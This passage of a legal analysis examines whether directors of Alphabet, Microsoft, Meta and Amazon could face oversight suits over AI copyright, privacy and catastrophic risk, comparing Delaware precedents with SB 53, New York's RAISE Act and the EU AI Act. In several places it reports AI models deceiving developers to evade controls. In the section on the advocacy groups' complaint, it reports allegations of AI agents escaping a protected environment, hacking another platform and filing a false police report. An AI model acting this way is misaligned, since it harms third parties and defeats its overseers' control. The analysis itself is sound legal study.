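| Status, early December 2026 | No reported ruling | No reported ruling | No response from Alphabet by late November |

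Proxy statements are documents companies send shareholders before a vote. Claims about them fall under federal securities law and are separate from the oversight claims.

**Microsoft.** Eric Anderson's *Shareholder Derivative Complaint for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that intellectual property is "a mission critical issue" for a software company, because Microsoft's software would be worthless if anyone could copy it and because Microsoft puts its recurring revenue at risk if it infringes other people's rights to build its own products. The first reason shows that copyright matters to Microsoft but has little to do with the company's own compliance. The second is more useful, because Microsoft has put its Copilot AI assistant into so many products that a legal defect in the underlying model could affect much of the business.

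Anderson also uses Microsoft's proxy statements to show what the directors knew. In 2024 and 2025 the company told shareholders, "The Board maintains direct oversight over AI strategy risk", and said that a board committee oversaw its policies on responsible AI. These statements make it hard for the directors to plead ignorance of the AI business, but they also help the directors, because a board that actively oversees AI has the sort of monitoring that *Marchand* required. A plaintiff bringing a no-system claim over catastrophic AI risk at Microsoft would have to show that this oversight did not cover that risk.

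**Apple.** Phil Rosen's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) accuses Apple of training language models on Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books, and a video model on 70.8 million clips taken from YouTube. It also accuses Apple of extracting voiceprints, the measurable features that identify a speaker, from recordings of audiobook narrators and others. Illinois law requires a company to inform people and get their written release first, and Rosen claims Apple did neither.

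The 60-page complaint never uses the phrase "mission critical". Rosen needs it less than Jack Marchand did, because he alleges that the directors knowingly adopted an unlawful strategy, not that they failed to monitor a central risk. California law may also favor him more than Delaware law would. California's statute does not let a company excuse directors from damages for an unexcused "pattern of inattention that amounts to an abdication" of duty or, in some circumstances, for reckless disregard of a serious risk. A win for Rosen would therefore be a limited guide to how Alphabet's or Meta's directors would fare.

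**Alphabet.** Rosen also brought the November suit, with the same law firm, against 13 directors and officers, including Pichai, Page and Brin. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) recounts his allegations that Google trained its Gemini, Imagen and music models on pirated datasets and on recordings taken from YouTube, and extracted voiceprints from "hundreds of thousands of hours" of speech. He cites several earlier suits against Google as proof that the defendants knew of the legal risk. He wants damages for Alphabet and "effective oversight of compliance" with copyright and biometric privacy law. The article's fairly detailed account of the claims does not include the phrase "mission critical".

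Rosen also objects to $169.6 billion that Alphabet spent buying its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, explains the theory that Alphabet paid inflated prices because investors did not know about the legal risk in Google's models. This argument does not depend on how large AI is within Alphabet, but it shows how a shareholder can trace a loss suffered by the whole company to the conduct of one part of it.

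### Weaknesses in the AI suits

Rosen's main difficulty is showing what the directors knew. In the Apple case he calls the "tidal wave" of copyright suits against AI developers "blazing red flags", and Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that he makes much the same argument about Alphabet. But many of those suits were against other companies. A lawsuit over Anthropic's use of pirated books is a warning to an Apple director only if the director knows that Apple did something similar. Rosen relies on technical papers in which Apple's researchers described their training data, but does not identify a director who read them. This would probably not be enough under the standard that Zurn applied in the second Boeing case. The suits against Apple itself are better warnings, but authors filed the first copyright class action against it only in September 2025,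 after much of the alleged copying.

None of the three complaints seems to draw on internal board records. Rosen bases the Apple complaint on legal filings, press releases and media reports, and Anderson describes a similar investigation. Unlike the shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing, Anderson and Rosen therefore have to infer what the directors knew from the directors' positions and the companies' public statements.

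The Apple complaint also contains careless errors. Rosen refers to eleven directors but names eight. He attributes a $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement to a case brought by music publishers, but the settlement was with authors, as the insurance broker Gallagher correctly reports. A footnote citing Apple's 2025 proxy statement links to a file apparently named after Adobe's. These mistakes do not defeat the legal theory, but they suggest that the lawyers adapted a template instead of investigating each board closely.

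Whether the companies broke the law is also less settled than the complaints imply. Anderson relies on a June 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup in a case against Anthropic. Alsup held that training a model on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but that fair use did not protect a library of pirated copies. Directors who honestly believed that their company's training was legal did not act in bad faith, even if a court later disagrees. That defence is weaker if they knew that the books were pirated.

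It is also unclear whether the companies have suffered enough harm to support the shareholder suits. Jill Fisch, a professor of business law at the University of Pennsylvania, told IIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, that a shareholder suit rests on a decision "that causes harm to the corporation". She was unsure whether the filing of copyright suits alone would be enough. A large judgment or settlement against Alphabet or Microsoft would strengthen the derivative cases considerably.

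### No Delaware ruling on AI oversight

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of 14 May 2026. *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Akerman, likewise reports no final decisions. This still appears to be true in early December 2026.

The recent suits may not change Delaware law on board oversight, because the shareholders filed them in federal court. Only federal courts can hear claims under the proxy rules, and a federal judge who hears one can also decide related state-law claims. In *Rosen v. Pichai*, a federal judge in California would therefore apply Delaware law to the duties of Alphabet's directors. Delaware judges could find the ruling persuasive but would not have to follow it. If the California judge dismisses the proxy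 claim early, the judge may decline to decide the oversight claim.

A decision for Rosen would concern copyright and voice recordings. No derivative suit against Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Apple appears to have alleged that the board failed to oversee catastrophic AI risk. Copyright holders have sued Meta and Amazon, but there seems to be no derivative suit against either company's board over AI training.

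### Why shareholders chose these risks

Courts are reluctant to second-guess business risks, such as a decision to release a powerful model early. Shareholders can get around that reluctance by basing their suits on copyright, privacy and antitrust law, which these companies have already been accused of breaking. How far any law now requires companies to control catastrophic AI risk is a separate and newer question.

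Shareholders can also take much of their case from existing lawsuits. The D&O Diary describes the Microsoft case as a "follow-on" suit, in which a shareholder blames the board for misconduct that others have already alleged against the company. Authors and publishers have identified the datasets, and government agencies have investigated Google's and Meta's privacy practices. The shareholder still has to prove what the directors knew, but does not have to establish the underlying misconduct from scratch.

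It also matters whether the company has lost money, and fines, settlements and legal fees are losses that are easy to count. Gallagher observes that plaintiffs' lawyers have little enthusiasm for a case when bad events cause no direct harm to the business. Catastrophic AI risk has not yet produced such a loss at any of these companies. A shareholder who sued today could show that the board had been careless about a grave danger, but would struggle to show how much the company had lost as a result.

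Like the Blue Bell and Boeing suits, an oversight suit over an AI catastrophe would probably come only after the harm, when victims and regulators had already brought their own claims. The absence of such suits is therefore weak evidence about how a court would treat one.

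## Which AI laws turn catastrophic risk into a compliance duty

A shareholder who sues a board over an AI catastrophe will probably need to name a law that the company broke. Delaware judges treat failing to oversee legal compliance very differently from failing to see the danger in a lawful business, and no Delaware court has held directors liable only for failing to see such a danger. Until recently, no law specifically required companies to control catastrophic AI risk. California and the European Union now have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws don't clearly cover all four companies, and the two American ones mostly require developers to assess their risks, publish their plans and report what goes wrong.

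### Why judges leave business risk to directors

Citigroup lost heavily in the financial crisis on securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the bank's exposure, but the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their oversight claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). The red flags the shareholders cited were mostly public news, such as falling house prices, rising foreclosures and losses at other banks. Chancellor William Chandler said these were signs of a worsening market, not of wrongdoing at Citigroup. The bank also had a risk-monitoring committee, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007.

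Chandler's reasons apply well beyond banking. Companies earn returns by taking risks, and a well-judged risk can still produce an enormous loss if something very unlikely happens. A judge who knows the outcome can't easily tell bad judgment from bad luck. If directors had to pay for such losses, they would take fewer risks than their shareholders want. Chandler concluded that losses from business risk, "even catastrophic losses", do not in themselves show misconduct. He also refused to hold directors with financial expertise to a higher standard.

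Chandler used "catastrophic" to mean ruinous to the company, not deadly to the public. But the directors of a technology company would still quote him, and would describe releasing a powerful model as a trade-off between risk and return. Chandler did accept that a claim over business risk might succeed "under some set of facts", but he did not describe those facts.

Ten years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery made the same distinction in *Clovis*, between a company's management of risk "inherent in its business plan" and its compliance with positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations. The drug-trial rules at Clovis were positive law. Most of a frontier AI developer's safety decisions have, until now, been about business risk.

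### SolarWinds: mission critical, but not illegal

The closest precedent for a suit over AI misuse involves SolarWinds, which makes software for managing organizations' computer systems. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to its main product, Orion, and used it to get into clients' networks. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 clients, including the Pentagon, and SolarWinds' shares fell almost 40 percent. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity.

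In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock wrote that cybersecurity "is mission critical" for online service providers. He dismissed the suit anyway, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the following year. Showing that a risk is mission critical is therefore not enough for a shareholder to win.

The board oversaw cybersecurity poorly. One committee heard one briefing on it, in February 2019, and never held the follow-up discussion listed in the slides. The full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack. If Blue Bell's board had treated food safety this way, the claim against it might well have gone forward.

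Glasscock dismissed the case for several reasons. The directors had given two committees responsibility for cybersecurity, which he considered a system, if a minimal one. None of the warnings that reached them was clear enough to imply bad faith. And SolarWinds had not broken any law. The shareholders cited guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a guide from the New York Stock Exchange, but neither was positive law. The SEC guidance concerned what companies tell investors about cyber risk and did not establish how they must manage it, and the shareholders did not claim that the exchange's guide was binding.

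Glasscock could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable for business risk because they acted in bad faith. An AI catastrophe is an obvious candidate. Suppose a company's own scientists told the board that a model would probably help someone kill thousands of people, and the directors approved its release without asking a question. It is hard to imagine a judge calling that an ordinary business decision. But Glasscock gave no example, and a shareholder who relied on this passage would be asking a court to hold directors liable for business risk for the first time.

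Glasscock also doubted that directors are sufficiently connected to the harm when outside criminals cause it. He quoted the Marriott ruling, which called the hotel company "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". This reasoning applies differently to the two main kinds of catastrophic AI risk. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen is a criminal third party, like the hackers, although a model that supplies the instructions contributes more to the crime than hacked software does. If a model escapes its developer's control and does the damage itself, there may be no outside criminal to blame, in which case the directors would lose most of this defence.

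### How serious the lawbreaking must be

Even a clear breach of law may not be enough to make directors liable. TransUnion, a credit bureau, agreed to a consent order with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017, and its shareholders alleged that it kept violating the order. In *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation* (2024), Vice Chancellor Lori Will observed that the shareholders' claim of lawbreaking for profit rested on a missing check box, the words "may not" in place of "not likely", and a heading in the wrong font size. She dismissed the claim, writing that the breaches directors ignored have to be "so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith".

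The TransUnion board had also taken legal advice. A lawyer who had worked for the bureau's enforcement division advised that the company could wait for the bureau's approval before carrying out part of its plan, and the general counsel passed this on to the directors at least five times. The bureau later disagreed, but that made no difference to Will because Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts, even if the advice is wrong. The directors of a technology company would have the same protection if competent lawyers had told them that an AI safety law did not apply to a particular model.

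In the second Boeing case, Zurn relied on all of these rulings and quoted a 2023 decision about an insurer: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Her description of a red flag, however, is slightly broader than Will's. It covers warnings that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Read literally, this would include a report that an AI model was about to cause a disaster without breaking any law. But she then discounted the reports of business risk that Boeing's board had received, so the broader wording helps shareholders only modestly.

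### The three AI laws compared

Shareholders therefore have good reason to look for a statute or regulation. Three laws address catastrophic risk from frontier models directly.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | The same | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25; regulators can add others |
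| Revenue test | Main duties apply above $500 million a year | The same | None |
| Harm addressed | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Largely the same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no number |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with a shorter deadline for imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
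| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Training operations are the individual calculations a computer performs to train a model, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Legislators use the number of operations as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model is likely to be.

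### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the main duties of covered developers are to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. Some of these duties apply to every developer of a frontier model, and others only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.

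The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers both misuse and loss of control. Reasonable people could disagree for years about whether such a risk is foreseeable and material, so "black and white" is too simple a description of legal risk.

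The most important provision for an oversight claim requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it reviews them before release. It must also cover risks from models used only internally. The law largely leaves the content of these safeguards to the company. According to the legislature's summary, published by CalMatters, the framework describes how the developer "approaches" national standards, international standards and industry best practice. But a company that ignores a safeguard it has published violates state law.

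In 2024 all four companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish similar frameworks. SB 53 makes that sort of promise legally binding on the developers it covers. If a company's framework required certain protections before releasing a model that could help make a biological weapon, and the directors knowingly allowed a release without them, a shareholder could allege deliberate lawbreaking. The provision also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks with few commitments they could violate.

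SB 53 also requires a large developer to let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, the developer must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors. AmerisourceBergen's board did not hear about the pharmacy's missing patient names because a management committee left the problem off a list. Under SB 53, managers could not lawfully filter out an employee's warning in that way. A board that received such a warning and did nothing would be in a much worse position than the Boeing directors, who received general reports about manufacturing.

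The duty concerns the developer's directors, and Gemini's developer is probably Google LLC, a subsidiary of Alphabet. The statute may be satisfied if the warnings reach Google's own officers and directors. An Alphabet shareholder would still have to show that Alphabet's board knew about the warnings or had made no good-faith effort to find out.

The reports to the state could matter in a similar way. A developer must report some incidents in which nobody is hurt. These include a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Zurn required a warning to resemble the harm that followed, and a report of such deception would resemble a later loss of control far more closely than most of the material in a board's papers.

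### New York and the question of federal pre-emption

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments, adopted in 2026, replaced much of the original text with California's definitions and duties. The earlier version applied only if harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. California's law has neither limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

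New York's act still differs in two important ways. Developers have 72 hours to report incidents, and the state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise large developers. That department regulates banks and insurers, so frontier developers may get something closer to the single, attentive regulator that made food and drug safety easy cases for the courts. The act imposes no duties on companies until January.

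In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026. If Congress overrode them without creating duties of its own, a shareholder suing over an AI catastrophe would lose the most obvious American laws to base a claim on.

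### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that comes from the most advanced models, could spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will.

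The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. It must also secure the model against theft and, above all, "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks. This last duty goes further than anything in the American laws. A company that follows a weak framework may comply with SB 53, but European regulators can find its safeguards inadequate and order it to improve them or withdraw the model.

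These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The delays that the EU agreed in 2026 mainly concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and do not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The Commission has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories are also expected to give someone clear responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, with a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, as a suggested choice. Such oversight is very close to what the courts found missing at Blue Bell and at Boeing before the crashes.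 Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show compliance by other means.

None of the Delaware rulings limits positive law to American law. Alphabet would pay a European fine out of the same funds as an American one, and a board that knowingly let the company defy European regulators could hardly argue that it had acted loyally just because the regulators were foreign.

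### Which of the four companies the laws cover

Google and Meta train some of the world's largest models. SB 53 almost certainly covers Google and very probably covers Meta, but outsiders have to estimate how much computing power they use because companies seldom publish it.

Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify. Both have invested heavily in other developers, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and both sell access to those developers' models. Investing in a developer or selling access to its models does not make a company a frontier developer under SB 53, which applies to whoever trains the model. ETO AGORA's text of the law requires a developer to count its affiliates' revenue, but it defines an affiliate by control, which a minority stake does not usually give. Affiliation would also affect only the revenue test, so it would not make Microsoft responsible for OpenAI's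 framework.

Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but nobody outside the two companies can be sure that SB 53 applies to either. The EU's rules probably cover both. In August 2025 Microsoft said it had trained MAI-1-preview, its first large in-house model of this kind, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and developers typically achieve about 40 percent of that. At that rate, a month's training would come to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but less than a sixth of California's. Microsoft would have had to run the chips for more than six months to reach California's threshold of 10^26. However, it has had time to train larger models since, and SB 53 also covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold.

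### Powerful models below the threshold

The threshold also looks increasingly doubtful as a measure of danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some more capable than any earlier model. It also said that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. If the same is true of Google or Meta, outsiders may be overestimating how many of their models SB 53 covers.

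A developer that has trained one model above SB 53's compute threshold must still have a framework, but the statute's duties concern its "frontier models", and a newer model that is more dangerous but more efficient may not legally qualify as one. A shareholder suing over a catastrophe could then find that the statute did not cover the model that caused it. The directors would argue, with support from *Citigroup* and *Bingle*, that the model's safety was a business risk.

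The European threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Meanwhile, it would be sensible for a company to apply its framework to smaller models voluntarily, although it is unclear whether failing to follow it for those models would violate SB 53.

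### Small fines and real duties

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about four minutes of profit. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which would be $12 billion on Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $403 billion, or more than a month's profit.

A legal duty binds directors just as much when the fine for breaching it is low. Delaware law does not let them treat a penalty as the price of a profitable violation, and Zurn repeated that they lack discretion "to consciously cause the corporation to act unlawfully". The AmerisourceBergen division that ran the syringe business pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour, but the law it had broken was meant to protect cancer patients. A court should likewise judge a breach of SB 53 by the purpose of the neglected duty rather than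 the size of the fine.

The size of the fine does affect what a shareholder can recover, and no law firm will spend years pursuing $1 million for Alphabet. The larger losses after a catastrophe would come from victims' lawsuits, departing customers and government restrictions, and the shareholder would have to connect those losses to the breach. That would be easier for some SB 53 duties than for others. The connection would be easy to see if a company released a model without a safeguard that its own framework required and an attacker exploited exactly that gap. Filing a risk assessment late, however, probably wouldn't have caused an attack six months afterwards.

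A company could also publish an honest but undemanding framework, follow it, file every report on time and still release a model that kills thousands of people. The company would have complied with SB 53, so the shareholder would have no violation of that law to cite. The shareholder might have a violation to cite under European law, because regulators could find that the company had not adequately mitigated the risk.

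Before any catastrophe, SB 53's clearest effect is on what directors should be asking. At any company the law covers, compliance is a legal matter, not a business risk. If the minutes of Alphabet's or Meta's board never mentioned the framework, the risk assessments or the incident reports, a shareholder could plead a no-system claim much like the one in Marchand. The directors could not dismiss the subject as a matter of commercial judgment, but they could still argue that frontier AI was not central enough to the company to require the board's own attention.

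### The White House Accord

Several companies have also made promises that no statute requires. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

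The accord is voluntary, so under the reasoning in *Bingle* it is not positive law. If anything, it is a weaker basis for a claim than the SEC's cybersecurity guidance, which explained legal duties of disclosure. Google's directors would not be breaking the law if the company missed the December deadline, and Microsoft's absence from the list does not make its directors any safer from an oversight claim.

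A promise can gain legal force in other ways. If Google or Meta wrote the audits into its published framework, SB 53 would require it to carry them out. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publicly claimed to have controls it lacked could violate the law even if it had no duty to adopt them. The audits may matter most because an outside auditor's finding that a company was ignoring its own safeguards would, if it reached the board, be a far clearer warning than the general reports in the second Boeing case.

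### The California suit against Google and Meta

Four advocacy groups are trying to establish a much broader duty. In November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies are developing systems they do not understand and cannot reliably control, and that they "must be stopped". Microsoft and Amazon are not defendants.

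The complaint opens with incidents from 2026 in which AI agents acted without human direction. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Its other opening examples include unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. News reports cited in the complaint attribute these examples to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, not Google's or Meta's.

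The opening pages' case against Google and Meta relies more on the companies' own statements. A 2025 paper by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged concerns about misuse in cyberattacks and biology and about keeping humans in control. These statements would help an Alphabet or Meta shareholder show that the danger was known. They do not show that either company broke the law, and *Citigroup* suggests that knowing about a danger is not enough.

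California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff can sue under "unlawful" to enforce other statutes and under "unfair" to challenge conduct that no other statute forbids. Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction or their money back but not damages, and they must have lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by showing it diverted resources to respond to a threat to its mission.

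The companies will presumably reply that the legislature has already decided how to regulate this risk. It chose transparency in SB 53 after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, and the state attorney general can enforce the law through civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes. A judge may be reluctant to let private groups obtain from a court what they could not get from the legislature. But SB 53 does not give companies permission to be careless as long as they file their reports, and the groups can argue that general law still applies to what the statute leaves out.

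A shareholder would gain most from an injunction. If a court ordered Google and Meta to stop a practice or adopt a safeguard, the order would bind them by name, whether or not their models met a threshold of training operations. The Facebook shareholders based their case on such an obligation, the FTC's consent order, and the case went to trial. Directors who knowingly let a company defy a court order on catastrophic risk could not defend that as a business judgment. *TransUnion* would still protect them against complaints about minor or technical breaches.

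Even without issuing an injunction, an appeals court could hold that a developer is legally responsible when its agents break into other people's systems. Ordinary laws against computer intrusion would then become a compliance matter for every company that deploys such agents, including Microsoft and Amazon. A trial judge's ruling would carry less weight because it would not bind other courts. If a court dismissed the case because the groups lacked the right to sue or because it deferred to the legislature, the dismissal would mean little for directors, since it would not settle whether the companies had acted lawfully.

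## How central frontier AI is to Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

None of the four companies reports frontier models as a separate business. Most of their revenue still comes from advertising, retail, office software and cloud computing, which directors accused of neglecting catastrophic AI risk would point out first. A shareholder would answer that frontier models now run inside many of those products. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon also plan to spend almost $600 billion together in 2026, much of it on AI data centres.

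Both arguments are about whether AI is commercially central, but the legal question is whether catastrophic AI risk is central, and the answers can differ. Suppose Google replaced Gemini, its family of frontier models, with an equally good product that could not help anyone build a weapon and never escaped its operators' control. Google's revenue would stay the same, but most of the catastrophic risk would disappear. A model that a company uses only internally may be the most dangerous thing it owns, even though the model earns nothing from customers.

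### Revenue, spending and stakes

| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July–September 2026 | July–September 2026 | Full year 2025 | July–September 2026 |
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $92.3 billion | $201.0 billion | $201.9 billion |
| Segments, by share of revenue | Google Services 75%; Google Cloud 24% | Agents and Infra 83%; Devices and Consumer 17% | Family of Apps 99%; Reality Labs 1% | North America 56%; International 21%; Amazon Web Services (AWS) 23% |
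| Notable lines within the segments | Search and related revenue 50% | Azure cloud services 36% | Advertising 98% | Advertising 10% |
| Cloud segment's share of operating income | 27% | No separate cloud segment | No cloud segment | 63% |
| AI revenue | No separate line | $37 billion a year (April 2026) | No separate line | No separate line |
| Capital spending | $51.4 billion; $195–205 billion forecast for 2026 (in July) | $45.2 billion; about $170 billion forecast for 2026 | $72.2 billion | $75.9 billion; $220 billion forecast for 2026 |
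| Own models | Gemini | MAI | Llama and its successors | Nova |
| Stakes in other developers | About 14% of Anthropic (2025) | About 25% of OpenAI (June 2026); a stake in Anthropic | None of comparable size | Stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI |

Google Services contains search, YouTube and Alphabet's other consumer products. Google Cloud is much smaller, but according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), its revenue doubled in a year and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion. That raised its share of Alphabet's operating income from about 12 percent to 27 percent.

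Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists three segments for the year to June. Productivity and Business Processes, mostly office software and LinkedIn, brought in 42 percent of revenue, Intelligent Cloud about the same, and More Personal Computing 16 percent. Microsoft changed its segments in October 2026. It now has one called "Agents and Infra", which had revenue of $76.8 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, and a much smaller one for devices and consumer products.

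American accounting rules base segments on how a company's top executive reviews the business. A shareholder could therefore cite the new structure as evidence that Microsoft's management sees AI agents and most of its business software as one enterprise. But the segment's name exaggerates the role of AI, because the segment also includes ordinary licences for office and server software (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai).

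Amazon divides its retail business by geography and reports AWS, its cloud business, separately. AWS earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion in operating income, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). That is nearly two-thirds of the profit from less than a quarter of the sales. But AWS also runs websites, databases and payroll systems, so these figures don't measure how much Amazon earns from AI.

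Meta has the simplest business of the four. It sells advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, and its Reality Labs segment makes headsets and smart glasses at a large loss.

### How much revenue depends on frontier models

The narrowest measure of AI's share of revenue counts only what customers pay specifically for AI. Microsoft said in April 2026 that its AI business had passed an annual run rate of $37 billion (a full year's revenue at the current pace), or about 11 percent of the company's revenue. The broadest measure counts every segment whose products use AI models, which would cover at least 83 percent of Microsoft's revenue and nearly all of Alphabet's.

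The narrow count understates AI revenue by leaving out customers who stay with Microsoft partly because its ordinary products now include AI. The broad count overstates it by treating the whole price of an office subscription as AI revenue, although most subscribers do not pay for the AI assistant. In July Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. The underlying software had over 450 million business seats at the start of the year, so roughly one seat in fifteen included the paid assistant.

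Boeing's figures were much easier to use because the dangerous product was an airliner and Boeing reported its airliners as a separate segment. Microsoft's accounts could support a judge's finding that frontier AI is a tenth of the business or more than four-fifths of it. That uncertainty helps the shareholder early in a case, when judges draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour, but it would help the directors at trial, where the shareholder would have to prove that frontier AI is central to the business.

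A company's prospects also matter, as well as its current revenue. Clovis had no sales, and the court looked at what its prospects depended on. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to become a business with more than $1 trillion in sales within five to ten years. That is more than all of Amazon sold in 2025. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

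The spending already exceeds the cash that some of these businesses generate. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). FN2's *Earnings Intelligence* notes that Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast by $15 billion in July, a quarter after its previous forecast. Companies that spend this much on AI data centres would struggle to argue in court that AI is a minor part of their business.

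Boards normally approve spending on this scale, so the directors have probably spent many hours discussing AI. That would make it difficult for them to say they had never considered its risks. But they may have discussed only costs and returns. Boeing's board also followed the certification of the 737 MAX closely, but the judge thought it did so mainly to keep track of production schedules and revenue.

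### A cost that the segments share

Alphabet used to report Google DeepMind among its experimental businesses. In 2023 it began counting the lab's costs as those of the parent company, explaining that AI was critical to its mission. Alphabet now does not assign the cost of developing its general AI models to any business segment.

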